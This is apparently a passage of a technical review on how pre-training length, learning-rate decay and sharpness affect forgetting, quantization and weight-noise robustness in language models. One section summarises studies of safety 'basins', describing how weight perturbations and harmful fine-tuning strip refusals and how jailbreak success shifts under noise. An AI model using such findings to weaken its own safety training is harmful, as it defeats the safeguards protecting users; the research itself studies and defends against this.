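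Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. At a fixed learning rate, the weights moved about the same distance however long the model had pre-trained, yet perplexity on web text rose more in models with more pre-training. Springer and colleagues also chose the learning rate that worked best for each new task, as engineers do in practice. Very long pre-training still led to worse perplexity on web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, Python code and two classification tasks. In two classification tasks, performance on the new task also became worse. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

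These results seem to conflict with the 2023 experiments on simplified data, in which training beyond convergence improved performance on later tasks. Springer and colleagues reply that pre-training on web text rarely converges, so the two are not comparable. They conjecture that growing sensitivity is universal, although in other experiments on language models, tolerance to noise increased during training.

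### A linear model of the U-shaped curve

A two-layer linear network can reproduce the effect. Its output is W₁W₂x, where W₁ and W₂ are d × d weight matrices, and training fits W₁W₂ to a fixed matrix A. The singular values of A, σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d, are the strengths of separate features of the task. If training starts from small weights and takes infinitely small steps, the network learns the features one at a time, strongest first.

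Suppose it has learned n features and every weight then receives noise of variance γ². The average loss becomes

Σ_{i>n} σ_i² + 2dγ² Σ_{i≤n} σ_i + d³γ⁴

The first sum is the error from features the network has not yet learned. The second is the damage from noise. It grows with each new feature because the noise in one layer passes through the weights of the other, and a feature of strength σ requires weights of size √σ in both. The last term is constant. Learning feature n lowers the original loss by σ_n² and adds 2dγ²σ_n to the damage, so it makes the noisy network worse whenever σ_n is below 2dγ².

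The table shows this calculation for five features of strength 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The noise variance is 0.05, which puts the threshold at 0.5.

| Features learned | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.81 |

Fine-tuning works in a similar way. If the new task has the same features with different strengths, fine-tuning moves each learned feature to its new strength and leaves the others at zero. Each extra feature learned in pre-training then adds (σ_new − σ_old)² to the forgetting. This exceeds the σ_old² gained by learning it if the feature is more than twice as strong in the new task. A penalty on moving away from the pre-trained weights delays the turning point but makes the network worse at the new task.

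In this explanation, sensitivity rises only because the network learns weaker and weaker features, each of which adds to the harm the noise can do. Real language models may behave differently, but the example shows that longer training can make a network more fragile without any learning-rate decay.

### Learning-rate decay as a possible cause

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, blame learning-rate decay during pre-training more than the number of tokens. They argue that decay makes a model sharper and that sharper models forget more.

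When four models of about a billion weights were fine-tuned to the same training loss, higher fine-tuning learning rates caused a greater loss of general ability, and the models' internal representations drifted further from the original. The proposed explanation is that drift is roughly proportional to step length, but progress on the new task is not, because a long step partly overshoots.

For example, suppose a step of length α lowers the fine-tuning loss by sα − ½κα², where s is the slope and κ the curvature. The drift per unit of progress is then proportional to

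1 / (s − ½κα)

With s = 1 and κ = 100, this is 1.33 for a step of 0.005 and 2 for a step of 0.01. Doubling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the step. In OLMo-1B, later checkpoints overshot more and drifted faster, much as if the fine-tuning learning rate had been higher.

To compare the sharpness of large models, Rofin and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.00001 to every weight and measured the average KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after adding it. They used 4,000 passages of text and ten draws of noise for each batch. Noise this small requires weights in a more precise format than bfloat16.

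For small noise, this divergence is (σ²/2) Tr(F), where F is the Fisher information. The measure therefore reflects average curvature, whereas Rofin and colleagues define sharpness as the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. To check that the measure could stand in for sharpness, they computed the top eigenvalue for checkpoints of the small model Pythia-14M, and the two quantities tracked each other closely throughout pre-training. The two could diverge in other models, because a few sharp directions can raise the top eigenvalue while adding little to the trace. Nobody has repeated the check on the larger models in the study.

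Five language models became sharper by this measure during pre-training. The most informative were SmolLM3, with three billion weights, and Apertus, with eight billion, because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it at the end. Sharpness in both models stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Kalra and colleagues saw similar timing in their model with about 100 million weights. Its preconditioned sharpness stayed near the stability threshold while the learning rate was constant and rose as the rate fell.

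Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, so they "technically cannot claim causality". They also report a direct test that did not support their explanation. Starting from a late SmolLM3 checkpoint, they continued pre-training for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the training was too short or that switching to different text disturbed it. The decay lasted for about two billion tokens, compared with roughly a trillion in the original training, so the result is weak evidence against their explanation.

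The controlled runs of Springer and colleagues pose a more serious problem. Models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive, and the final learning rate cannot explain this because it was zero in every run.

The time spent at a low learning rate might explain why longer runs are more sensitive. The controlled runs lowered the rate along a cosine curve stretched to fit their length, so it was below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last 18% of training, or about 0.7 billion tokens in the shortest run and 24 billion in the longest. When the rate is that low, the 2/η threshold barely limits sharpness, and a longer run gives sharpness more time to rise. The controlled runs therefore rule out the final rate as the explanation but do not separate the effect of the number of tokens from the effect of the length of the decay.

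### Quantization as a perturbation

Quantization provides another way to test the two explanations. It replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of allowed values. If these are a distance Δ apart and a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between them, the rounding error e is spread evenly from −Δ/2 to Δ/2. Its mean is zero and its variance is

(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12

If the errors in different weights are independent, rounding acts like random noise with σ² = Δ²/12, and the expected rise in loss is

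(Δ²/24) Tr(H)

For a group of weights between −0.1 and 0.1, four bits allow 16 values, so Δ is 0.0133 and the typical error is 0.0038, almost 400 times the noise that Rofin and colleagues added. Three bits allow only eight values, which raises Δ to 0.0286 and multiplies the predicted damage by 4.6. The second-order formula may not hold for perturbations this large.

Practical methods depart from the formula in other ways. They usually give each group of about 128 weights its own scale, so one unusually large weight can increase the rounding error for the whole group. GPTQ, a popular method, chooses the rounded values so that each layer's output on sample text stays close to the original. This steers the errors away from sensitive directions, so the formula should overestimate the damage. A model is also rounded only once, so the effect of the loss's slope does not average out as it would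 over many random draws.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, used GPTQ to quantize hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. They measured quantization error as the rise in loss divided by the original loss. In SmolLM3, this error grew quickly at the start of training, stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens, and rose sharply when the learning rate fell. In the OLMo-2 models, it rose gradually while the learning rate followed a slow cosine curve, then sharply during the short, steep decay at the end.

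Dividing by the original loss slightly exaggerates the error late in training, because the original loss is lower then. A rise of 0.1 is 4.0% of a loss of 2.5 and 4.2% of a loss of 2.4, so this effect is far too small to produce the jump. The curve for Apertus was less clear, with large, erratic errors from the beginning that may indicate numerical problems.

To separate the effect of training length from that of learning-rate decay, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate. At six points between 12 and 100 billion tokens, they branched off a run and decayed its learning rate. After the decay, all six runs had similar quantization error. With cosine schedules, however, the error depended on the length of training. They conclude that the learning-rate schedule mostly explains why earlier studies found that longer training makes models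 harder to quantize.

The curvature changed at the same time as the error. The Hessian trace was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during decay. The top eigenvalue also rose for a while early in the constant period, but the next-largest eigenvalues stayed low. During decay, all 25 tracked eigenvalues increased. This fits the formula for rounding error, which depends on the trace and is little affected by a single large eigenvalue.

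Higher peak learning rates gave lower quantization error, even among models with nearly the same validation loss. Rounding moved the models trained at higher rates further, but they lay in wider basins, so their loss rose less. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also checked whether the growth of the gradient near the end of training was responsible for the quantization error. A modified optimiser reduced that growth but left the error almost unchanged.

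This is the best evidence that decay matters more than the number of tokens, but the longest run had only 625 tokens per weight, compared with more than 4,000 in the longest run of the 30-million-weight model in the earlier study. In a smaller model with 70 million weights, the error still grew with the token budget, though more slowly than under a cosine schedule. Decay probably causes most of the sudden rise in large models, and very long training may separately cause a slower rise in small ones.

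Sensitivity can also fall during training. In SmolLM3, quantization error fell when its developers trained it on longer passages, rose during a stage of training on reasoning, and fell again during instruction tuning. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found large swings with a different test. They changed the weights of a small model by about one part in 100,000, continued training with and without the change on the same batches, and compared the results. The two versions disagreed on about 27% of their top predictions after another 1,000 steps when the test started from step 2,000, but on no more than 1.5% when it started from step 4,000. The average loss stayed almost the same in both cases, so this test measures how far two training runs separate, not how much damage the change does.

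### Pre-training that reduces forgetting

If decay and sharpness cause forgetting, a change in the pre-training recipe should reduce it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this in more than 80 pre-training runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They start from the second-order expansion. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ_FT, and the slope of the pre-training loss is small enough to ignore, then

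forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ_FT‖² κ, with κ = Δ_FTᵀ H Δ_FT / ‖Δ_FT‖²

Forgetting is thus half the squared distance times the curvature along the fine-tuning path. During pre-training, nobody knows which direction fine-tuning will take, so the best available option is to reduce curvature more generally.

The most direct intervention was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Watts and colleagues pre-trained models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights with and without SAM, then fine-tuned each on up to five data sets at many learning rates. They compared forgetting between models that had learned the new task equally well, since a model can forget less simply because it learned less.

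Two 60-million-weight models were pre-trained on 192 billion tokens, one ordinarily and one with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Fine-tuning on StarCoder, a collection of computer code, raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 in the ordinary model and 0.1 in the SAM model. The SAM model therefore forgot 80% less, although its loss before fine-tuning was similar or slightly higher. SAM reduced forgetting least for instruction tuning, perhaps because that data was closest to the pre-training text.

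SAM's advantage grew with the number of pre-training tokens. It persisted between models with the same pre-training loss, so it was not simply a result of SAM training more slowly. Using SAM's extra computation to train the ordinary models on more tokens might not have helped them, since longer training made them more fragile.

Watts and colleagues chose the peak learning rate that gave the lowest pre-training loss at each token budget. For the 60-million-weight model, that rate fell from 0.001 at the smallest budget to 0.0003 at the largest, so part of the extra sensitivity after long training may come from the lower learning rate.

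They also tested random noise scaled to the current size of each layer's weights, whereas Springer and colleagues had scaled it to the weights' size at the start of training. SAM models again degraded less, and their advantage was largest at the highest token budgets. Differences in the overall size of the layers' weights therefore do not explain SAM's benefit.

Two changes to the learning rate also helped, without any extra computation:

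- **A higher peak.** The lowest pre-training loss came from a peak rate of 0.0003, but forgetting after fine-tuning on code kept decreasing as the peak rose. Damage from 4-bit rounding was lowest at 0.003, the highest rate they tried.
- **A shorter decay.** Lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best pre-training loss, whereas a decay over the last 5% gave the best balance between learning and forgetting.

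We would expect these results if learning rate decay causes sensitivity, and unlike the SmolLM3 measurements, they come from deliberately changing the schedule. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) removes the decay entirely.

Averaging recent checkpoints is another alternative to learning-rate decay. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged five checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate. At full precision, the averaged model was worse than models trained with decay, but after rounding to three bits, it matched or beat them.

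### SAM in a larger model

Because learning-rate decay seemed to be the critical period, Watts and colleagues also tried using SAM only during that phase. In the 60-million-weight model, this kept much of the benefit and increased training compute by only about 10%. They then took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on four trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with a falling learning rate, once with the ordinary optimiser and once with SAM.

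The two resulting models averaged 43.2 and 42.9 on ten standard tests. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the SAM model's average score fell 31% less than the other model's. The drop was 22% smaller after fine-tuning on another mathematics data set and 35% smaller after instruction tuning, but no smaller after fine-tuning on text about music. The ten tests include GSM8K, which has the same kind of problem as MetaMath, so for the mathematics data the average reflects both what the model forgot and what it learned.

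SAM also reduced the damage from rounding to four bits by 40%, but most of that gain came from GSM8K.

| Scores | Ordinary, full precision | Ordinary, 4-bit | SAM, full precision | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tests | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| The other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

Without GSM8K, SAM reduces the damage by only about 17%, measured from the ordinary model's original score as in the headline figure. GSM8K problems require a chain of correct steps, so small errors may accumulate, which cannot happen in the same way in a multiple-choice question. The benefit for that kind of task could be real and important, but the comparison uses only one pair of models and does not show a 40% improvement on all tasks.

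### Whether lower curvature explains the gains

Watts and colleagues checked their reasoning on the 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code by measuring the curvature of the loss along the actual path of fine-tuning. The curvature rose with the number of pre-training tokens, but it rose more slowly with SAM and was lower after pre-training at higher peak learning rates. They conclude that the gains come from a flatter landscape along that path rather than from shorter moves during fine-tuning.

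The second-order formula was much less successful at predicting the size of the forgetting, which it usually overestimated. The error was small for low fine-tuning learning rates and small token budgets, and grew as either increased. The formula was also less accurate for ordinary models than for SAM models. It therefore worked worst for ordinary models after long pre-training, where SAM's advantage was greatest.

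Watts and colleagues treat the formula as an approximate upper limit on forgetting and say that lower curvature explains the gains. But lowering that limit does not guarantee less forgetting, especially when the limit is loose. Their measurements show that curvature and forgetting fall together, but not that the change in curvature is large enough to account for the change in forgetting. The path of fine-tuning also depends on the pre-trained model, so the curvatures of the two models are along different directions.

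Springer and colleagues had found the opposite error. In their 30-million-weight models, the second-order formula greatly underestimated the loss, both after large random noise and along the path of fine-tuning on a news-classification task. They concluded that rising curvature at the trained weights could not fully explain the growing sensitivity, and that moving into the wider region around those weights must also become more harmful. The two studies used different models, data and training recipes, and it is not clear which difference explains the opposite errors. In both, curvature at the trained weights predicts the effects of small changes well but those of a full round of fine-tuning poorly.

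Forgetting depends on how fine-tuning proceeds, not only on the pre-trained weights. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) revisits the overtrained models and shifts gradually from the pre-training loss to the loss on instruction data, instead of switching abruptly. Another version keeps a fixed share of pre-training text throughout. Both weakened the effect of overtraining while preserving good performance on the new task. SAM's benefits also added to those of elastic weight consolidation, a fine-tuning method that penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its Fisher information. A sensitive model therefore need not forget if fine-tuning avoids the directions in which the pre-training loss rises fastest.

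## Regions around large language models where random noise does little harm

Adding random noise to a language model's weights can raise its loss without changing its answers. In some models, the answers to a set of questions stay the same until the noise reaches a certain size, then go wrong together. The region of weights where a score stays nearly constant is called a basin. A wide basin suggests that the model will still work well after its weights are rounded or trained further, but the basin's width depends on which score researchers choose and which directions they move the weights in.

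### Refusals under random weight changes

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, studied LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, four chat models that have seven or eight billion weights and normally refuse harmful requests. For each model they drew a random direction in weight space and rescaled each layer's part of it to the length of that layer's weights. They then added α times this direction to the weights, with α between −0.5 and 0.5. This is relative noise, since at α = 0.1 every layer moves by 10% of its own length.

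At each point, the model answered 80 harmful requests, always choosing the most likely next token. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals. All four models refused about as often as before when close to their original weights, but further out, refusals disappeared almost completely within a short distance. The basins differed in width and depth between models, and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version.

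Peng and colleagues divided each axis into only 20 steps, so neighbouring points are about 0.05 apart. The edge looks abrupt at this resolution, but the change could be gradual over about 5% of the norm of a layer's weights.

Counting phrases also has an obvious weakness. A model too damaged to write sentences will not write a refusal either, so the program counts its nonsense as a harmful answer. LLaMA2's answers along one direction show how much this matters:

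| α | Simple arithmetic problem | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| −0.25 | Correct | Complied |
| 0 | Correct | Refused |
| 0.25 | Failed to solve it | Refused |
| 0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |

At α = −0.25 the model had lost its refusals but could still write fluently and do the sum. At both ends of the range it had lost these abilities too. Perplexity on ordinary prompts stayed low until the magnitude of α exceeded about 0.4, so a general breakdown of the model explains the outermost points but not the edge of the basin. Peng and colleagues found the same shape when LLaMAGuard 2, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers, and again with a second set of requests.

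The program can also wrongly count a response as a refusal. LLaMA2's base model, which has no safety training, sometimes repeated the chat model's instructions when given them, and the program mistook their safety wording for a refusal.

### How the prompt affects the basin

Peng and colleagues summarise a basin with a score called VISAGE, the percentage of harmful requests that fail, averaged over the sampled points. Three random directions gave a stable average for LLaMA2. The score leaves out points where every request succeeds, so it describes the basin's depth more than its width. Suppose one model refuses every harmful request in a tenth of the tested range and none elsewhere. Another refuses all of them in half the range and half of them in the rest. The first scores 100 and the second 75, although the second is safer over most of the range. Peng and colleagues call the score an average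 depth and suggest adding a separate measure of width.

The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. With the same weights, an early version of Mistral scored 74 with its default prompt, 21 with no prompt and 86 with LLaMA2's prompt, which asks for safe answers. The basin therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, just as curvature depends on the data set as well as the model.

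Slightly perturbing the weights of an older version of Vicuna made it comply with harmful requests less often when it had no system prompt. Peng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model's training rarely included inputs without a system prompt.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, were also sensitive to noise. Some small changes to the weights made LLaMA2 and Vicuna much more resistant to them. The evidence for LLaMA2 is limited, because only six such prompts were available and four of them worked on the original model. Adding noise before each answer might be a simple defence, though Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could design prompts against several noisy copies at once.

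### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. When they tested LLaMA2 on multiple-choice questions about algebra, American history and foreign policy, the scores changed gradually along the perturbation direction, with no comparable edge. The algebra score had a second peak at α = 0.2, but a single-subject test has so few questions that this could be due to chance.

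By contrast, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, find basins for mathematics and coding as well as safety. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025), pre-training creates a large basin in which the model keeps its basic abilities, and fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for specific abilities. A model that leaves one of the smaller basins can therefore lose its refusals but still write fluently, as LLaMA2 did at α = −0.25.

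They also report that basins emerge as models grow and that larger models tolerate more noise, even though noise of a fixed σ moves them further from their original weights.

Part of the disagreement about mathematics may come from the tests. A multiple-choice answer usually depends on one comparison among four options, and the model may score the right one only slightly above the others. If this margin is small on some questions and large on others, the answers change at different noise levels and the average score declines smoothly. Refusals of similar requests probably resemble one another more closely, so they can disappear at about the same noise level.

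To check that their random directions were typical, Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7.6 billion weights. The result supports the claim that over 90% of directions leave the safety score unchanged at σ = 0.01. A test like this can reach the usual 5% significance level with only 29 random directions, provided all of them are harmless. If only 90% of all directions were harmless, the probability of that happening would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%.

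The paper gives inconsistent values of σ for its experiments, so the noise level in this result is less certain than the percentage. Noise with σ = 0.01 would be surprisingly large. In a layer whose typical weight is 0.02, for example, it corresponds to α = 0.5, the level at which LLaMA2 produced nonsense in Peng and colleagues' experiments. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the models differ, but the 0.01 figure needs an independent check.

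Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, gives separate evidence of a wide basin. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) adds random noise of the same scale to every weight in the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and leaves the attention layers alone. Noise with σ = 0.004 moved the weights a distance of about 404 but lowered accuracy on the material to be unlearned only from 58.3% to 56.2%. After the noise, the model scored 74.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 66.8% after an unlearning method that moved the weights a similar distance, 443. The test used a single random seed.

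*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) finds that standard safety training can leave a model vulnerable to weight noise, quantization and noise in its internal signals. The paper proposes a second stage of safety training, applied only to the layers that matter most for robustness, that compares the loss at perturbed weights instead of computing gradients. Small errors in the weights can therefore weaken refusals in some models, so engineers cannot assume that a model has a wide safety basin because others do.

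### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

The landscape can be flat in over 90% of directions and still drop steeply in the rest, since random noise puts almost none of its length along any particular sharp direction. Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst directions and found the landscape consistently sharp along them. They found that harmful fine-tuning, which trains a model to drop its safeguards, moves the weights in directions close to the worst ones. It can therefore undo safety training with a much smaller change to the weights than random noise would need.

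They argue that a model should keep its earlier abilities if it stays inside the basin during ordinary fine-tuning. This is plausible if fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that affect those abilities much as random ones do, but the random-noise test does not establish that. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of a new loss, and the new task may share sharp directions with the old ones. Earlier experiments on forgetting also give reason for doubt, because pre-training loss rose considerably after ordinary fine-tuning on code or mathematics.

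Peng and colleagues also use the basin to explain the effects of fine-tuning. Training on harmful examples moved LLaMA2 out of the basin, while adding an equal number of safe examples kept the model inside and preserved its refusals. They showed this on a plane through the original model and the two fine-tuned ones, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the path of fine-tuning and would miss most of the movement.

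The plot shows the result clearly but does not explain much. The model trained on mixed data is inside the basin because it still refuses harmful requests, and the basin is by definition the set of weights with which the model refuses them. The basin would explain the result only if researchers measured its edge beforehand and then predicted which training runs would cross it.

Peng and colleagues compute the VISAGE score before any fine-tuning, so it can serve as a prediction of this kind. LLaMA2 scored higher than Vicuna and, after the same harmful fine-tuning, usually complied with a slightly smaller share of harmful requests. But both models had lost most of their refusals by then, and one pair of models is too few to show that the score is predictive. The paper also gives two scores for the same version of Vicuna, 73.3 and 77.4, so the difference from LLaMA2's 85.3 is uncertain.

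### The smoothing bound

Chen and colleagues also prove a result that covers every direction, including the worst. It uses randomized smoothing, a technique that other researchers had developed to protect image classifiers against small changes to their inputs. Let s(θ) be a score between 0 and 1, and let S(θ) be its average after adding normal noise of scale σ to the weights:

S(θ) = E[s(θ+ε)], with ε normal and of scale σ

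For any change δ in the weights, however chosen,

S(θ+δ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(S(θ)) − ‖δ‖/σ )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

The bound comes from the worst-case landscape consistent with the measured average. In that landscape, the score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and δ points straight at the boundary. Suppose the noisy model scores 0.9 on average. Then 90% of the noise draws land on the side that scores 1, so the model is 1.28σ from the boundary, because 90% of standard normal draws lie below 1.28. A shift of length σ leaves the model 0.28σ from the boundary, and only 61% of draws then land on the side that scores 1. The average score after the shift is therefore 0.61, and no other landscape with the same starting average gives a lower one.

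With σ = 0.003, the shift in this example has a length of 0.003. The noise is vastly longer:

σ√n = 0.003 × √(7.6 billion) ≈ 260

Qwen2.5-7B might score 0.9 under noise that moves it a distance of 260, but its guaranteed score would fall to 0.61 for a deliberate shift about 87,000 times shorter. The guarantee falls this much because noise of length 260 moves the model only about 0.003 along any one direction, so the score under noise doesn't show whether performance drops sharply slightly further away in that direction.

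Adam's first step changes most weights by about the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 7.6 billion weights, the step has a length of about 0.87, 290 times the shift in the example. A single fine-tuning step would thus reduce the guaranteed score to practically zero. To keep the guarantee at 0.61 after that step, the model would have to score 0.9 under noise of 0.87 on every weight, which is far larger than almost all the weights.

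If the noisy model scores 0.99 instead of 0.9, the guarantee after a shift of 0.003 rises from 0.61 to 0.91, but the shift at which the guarantee falls to one half increases only from 0.0038 to 0.0070.

The guarantee also applies only to the shifted model's average score under random noise, not to its score without noise. A model could score 0 at the shifted weights and 1 almost everywhere around them without violating the bound. To rely on the guarantee in practice, the developer would have to add fresh noise to the weights each time the model ran, or show separately that the model does at least as well without noise.

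The certificate is therefore correct but gives very little protection against fine-tuning, harmful or otherwise. Its value is mainly theoretical, since it proves that average-case tolerance places some limit on worst-case damage and that the protected distance grows in proportion to the noise a model can tolerate. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a particular fine-tuning run is safe.

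Chen and colleagues extend the guarantee to changes in the input. The link between inputs and weights is easiest to see in a single layer that multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W. Changing the input by d has the same effect on the output as changing the weights by E:

W(x+d) = (W+E)x, with E = W d xᵀ / ‖x‖²

The length of E is ‖Wd‖/‖x‖. If x has length 100 and d moves the layer's output by 0.1, the equivalent weight change has length 0.001, and the bound in the example above gives 0.83. A real text has a different vector for every token, and a single weight change would have to reproduce the effect on all of them, so the equivalent weight change may be much longer.

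### Training for a wider basin

If a wide basin protects a model's abilities, it makes sense to widen it during training. Chen and colleagues tried this on a language model with 127 million weights, using a Gaussian-noise optimiser. Hardware engineers use this kind of random-noise training to make networks tolerate errors in a chip, whereas Chen and colleagues used it to preserve earlier abilities during later fine-tuning. The model withstood more noise and lost less of its earlier abilities when they fine-tuned it.

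The runs with dropout complicate this explanation, because those models also tolerated noise but forgot more during fine-tuning. Some tolerance is unsurprising, since dropout switches off random neurons, but the result shows that a wider basin in random directions is not enough to prevent forgetting. The noise optimiser may help partly for some other reason, such as reducing curvature along the directions that fine-tuning takes.

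The model is also about 60 times smaller than Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues find that basins emerge as models get larger, so a method that helps a small model without a wide basin might add less to a large model that already has one. Sharpness-aware minimization, by contrast, has reduced forgetting in the larger OLMo-2-1B.

### Right-or-wrong scores and likelihood

The basin has a flat floor when Chen and colleagues use right-or-wrong scores, but not when they measure likelihood, which changes smoothly as the noise grows. The basin may therefore come from the scoring rather than the landscape.

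This could happen in a simple case where a language model chooses between two outputs and the right one leads by 5 logits. Noise in the weights adds a normally distributed error to that lead. The right output wins as long as the lead stays positive, but the loss depends on the lead's exact size. The last column is for an answer that requires 100 such choices in a row, with independent errors.

| Standard deviation of the error, in logits | Average loss | Single choice correct | All 100 choices correct |
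|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.011 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.038 | 99.4% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 84% | 0% |

The loss rises from the start and is 63% higher at an error of 1 logit, but fewer than one choice in a million has changed by then. Between errors of 1 and 5 logits, the score of the long answer falls from 100% to almost nothing, without any sudden jump in the loss. So a flat region with a steep edge can appear even when the loss changes smoothly, if the score depends only on which choice ranks highest.

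Real errors are not independent, because a single draw of noise affects every token the model chooses, and a different token does not always spoil an answer. Still, the calculation suggests why accuracy could drop more abruptly with increasing noise on long answers in mathematics and code than on multiple-choice questions. It is also consistent with the results of rounding OLMo-2-1B to four bits, which hurt performance on school mathematics far more than on the other tests.

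The effect of model size is the best evidence that right-or-wrong scoring only partly explains the wide basins. Chen and colleagues find them mainly in large models, even though small models are scored the same way, so the models must also differ in some other way.

Larger models may have wider basins because noise disturbs their outputs less, because their right outputs lead by more logits, or both, so the difference need not come from curvature. In the simple model, the share of wrong choices depends only on the ratio of the error to the lead. A larger language model with a lead of 10 logits instead of 5 would therefore tolerate twice as much noise, even if the noise disturbed its logits just as much. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to report each model's lead and the change in its logits, not just its final score.

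Even if thresholding accounts for most of the flat floor, the floor still applies to anyone who always takes the model's most likely token, as the tests do. Their output stays the same as long as the noise doesn't change which tokens rank first. But many applications sample tokens according to their probabilities, and then a fall in likelihood can change the output well before the most likely token changes. The basin should therefore be narrower, or its floor less flat, when a model samples its answers. Peng and colleagues always took the most likely token, so their results do not cover this case.

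A model in a wide basin can still have a large Hessian, so it is not necessarily at a flat minimum in that sense. Researchers have to use the loss to study curvature. Engineers can use the benchmark score to check whether a model still answers correctly after its weights are rounded.

### Whether the basin widens or narrows during training

Chen and colleagues report that the basin widens as training proceeds. This seems to contradict Springer and colleagues, who found that the same noise does more damage the longer a model has trained. Four differences between the experiments could explain at least part of the conflict.

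Springer and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity on web text. Perplexity averages over every token, including many for which no candidate is clearly the most probable. A right-or-wrong score records only whether the answer is still correct after noise is added. Longer training could widen the gap in probability between the model's answer and the alternatives on benchmark questions, while making its exact probabilities on other text more sensitive to noise.

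Whether a basin widens or narrows during training also depends on how its edge is defined. Suppose a model's loss falls from 3.4 to 3.0 during training, while the increase in loss caused by noise of a given size grows from 0.1 to 0.3, making the model three times as sensitive. If the edge is the point where the loss reaches 3.5, the loss can now rise by 0.5 before reaching the edge, compared with 0.1 earlier. If the increase in loss is proportional to the square of the noise size, the later model tolerates 1.29 times as much noise, so the basin has widened by 29% even though sensitivity has tripled. If the edge is instead a fixed rise of 0.1 above the model's loss at each stage, the basin has narrowed by 42%.

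Springer and colleagues used noise that did not grow with the weights during training, and noise with one σ for all weights does not grow with them either. Weight growth alone therefore cannot explain why the two studies disagree, although the two methods distribute the noise differently among the layers. Weight growth would matter in a test like that of Peng and colleagues, where the noise is proportional to the current weights.

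Rofin and colleagues, who also found rising sensitivity, used σ = 0.00001, 300 times smaller than the 0.003 in the smoothing example. Noise that small measures curvature at the centre of the basin and gives little information about where the edge is. A basin could become more curved at the centre while its edge moved outward.

The clearest basins appear in models with billions of weights, but the controlled experiments on longer pre-training used far smaller models. If basins emerge with scale, the smallest models may never have had one to widen. Model size cannot be the full explanation, because Rofin and colleagues found increasing sensitivity in models with up to eight billion weights.

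Language models move into flatter regions early in pre-training but tend to become more sensitive when the learning rate falls, which it did in every controlled run by Springer and colleagues. Comparing an early checkpoint with a later one could therefore show the basin widening if the later one comes from the middle of training, or narrowing if it comes after the learning rate has decayed.

The metric is the first difference to examine, because changing it requires no new training. Developers have published checkpoints of SmolLM3 from before and after its learning rate began to fall. An experiment could add the same noise to each checkpoint at several scales and record both the loss and right-or-wrong scores, to test whether the two measures move in opposite directions within a single model. If they did, the findings would not conflict. If the basin narrowed during the decay by both measures,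 the learning-rate schedule would be the more likely reason for the disagreement.

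## Random weight changes that improve a language model

Random weight noise that barely changes a model's average benchmark score can still raise the score in individual draws. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that such draws are common around large language models. They made several thousand randomly perturbed copies of a model, had the best ones vote on each answer, and often matched or beat standard training methods. Later work disputes how much this result reveals about the loss landscape, because voting among varied answers can help even when no copy is better than the original.

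### How often noise raises the score

Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that noise raises a score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ+ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ], with ε normal and of scale σ

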